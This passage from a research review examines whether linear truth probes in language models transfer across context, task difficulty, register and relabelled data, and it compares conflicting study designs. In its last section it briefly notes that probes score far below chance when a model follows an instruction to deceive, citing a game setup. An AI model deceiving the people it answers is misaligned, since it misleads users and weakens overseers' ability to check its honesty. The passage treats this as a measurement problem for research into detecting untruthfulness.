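Adding information to a prompt can also change the direction. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) had four models support or refute statements, with and without a relevant passage. They subtracted the activations for false replies from those for true replies in each condition. The two resulting differences were nearly perpendicular in early layers and most similar in middle or later ones. Some of that similarity could come from the instructions, because for any one statement, both differences also include the difference between being told to support it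 and being told to refute it.

Probes also transfer less well to harder versions of a task. A model can judge "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" by checking two facts, and probes trained on such statements worked about as well as probes for simple facts. With five cities, the model has to count. On five-city statements, a probe trained on them had an AUROC of 0.82, while the two-city probe scored only 0.57. The drop began at three cities. Similarly, probes trained on one arithmetic operation did worse on two and worse still on three.

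A probe may fail to transfer to a hard task for reasons other than a separate truth direction. With the instruction to judge correctness, even a probe trained on three-operation arithmetic scored only 0.59 on new examples, so there may have been little signal for any probe to find. The five-city statements are more informative, because a probe trained on them detected something that the two-city probe didn't. The paper doesn't compare these scores with the models' own answers, which would help show whether the models make no judgement or store it in another form.

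Truth directions can transfer more reliably when the subject stays the same. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that a truth direction for medical statements transferred across writing styles and specialties, and to a varying extent across source collections, but failed on negation.

### Changing what counts as true

A probe's direction can also change while the model's activations stay the same. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, trained sAwMIL's is-true probe on 16 models, using the statements about cities, medicines and words described earlier. They then relabelled as true some of the statements that are neither true nor false, and retrained the probe. They call a truth representation stable if this hardly changes the probe's classifications.

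The added statements were about invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", or about fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". As a control, they also used random noise with the same mean and variance as real activations. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed:

| Relabelled as true | Cities | Medicines | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
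| Invented names | 4.8% | 12.2% | 40.6% |
| Fiction | 1.1% | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| Random noise | 2.8% | 4.2% | 7.3% |

The paper's counts imply that the probe classified 70% of true statements about words as true before the invented statements were added to the "true" class, and 45% afterwards. For true statements about cities and medicines, the share rose slightly.

The direction rotated most with invented names, in some models by nearly 90 degrees for words. But rotation alone is poor evidence that a representation is unstable. In the earlier example, true statements are at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 1.73). The is-true probe has the direction (0.87, −0.5). If invented statements also count as true, the best direction is (0.87, 0.5), which is 60 degrees away. Both probes classify every true statement correctly, and the model's representation is the same in both cases.

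Dies and colleagues attribute the changed verdicts to unfamiliarity, because the activations for invented statements lie much closer to those for true statements than the activations for fiction do. The number of statements may also matter. The word dataset has 3,500 invented statements and 2,469 true ones, so the invented ones outnumber the true ones in the new "true" class. In the other two datasets, they are a minority. Repeating the test with equal numbers of invented and true statements would show how much of the 40.6% comes from the meaning of the words.

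### Where the disagreements come from

Some of the conflicting results have a clear cause, because only one thing changed. The reversal on negated city statements comes from the layer, since probes with the same training data, labels and token position transferred well a few layers later. The shifts that Dies and colleagues measured come entirely from the labels. Labels also explain why a probe can score far below chance when a model follows an instruction to deceive, as in Jayabahu's game. The effect of "Answer:" comes from the prompt and the role it gives the last token.

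The main disagreement, between good transfer across five kinds of truth and poor transfer across seven tasks, has no such simple explanation, because the experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Azizian and colleagues | Ying and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Model's own answers to questions | Mostly claims supplied in true and false versions |
| Label | Whether the answer is correct | Whether the claim is true, or the reply honest |
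| Tokens | Stop token, or the one before it | Average over the reply |
| Layer | Last, or three quarters of the way through | 33 of 80 |
| Largest model | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |

The labels are a likely cause of the separate directions. A probe trained on a model's own answers can learn to detect easy questions, and the signs of an easy biology question may be useless for arithmetic. Supplied claims avoid much of this problem because the true and false versions concern the same fact. The choice of layers could also contribute, since Azizian and colleagues tested only the later part of each model. Comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question, at every layer, would show whether the tasks in their study still have separate directions when difficulty no longer predicts the label.
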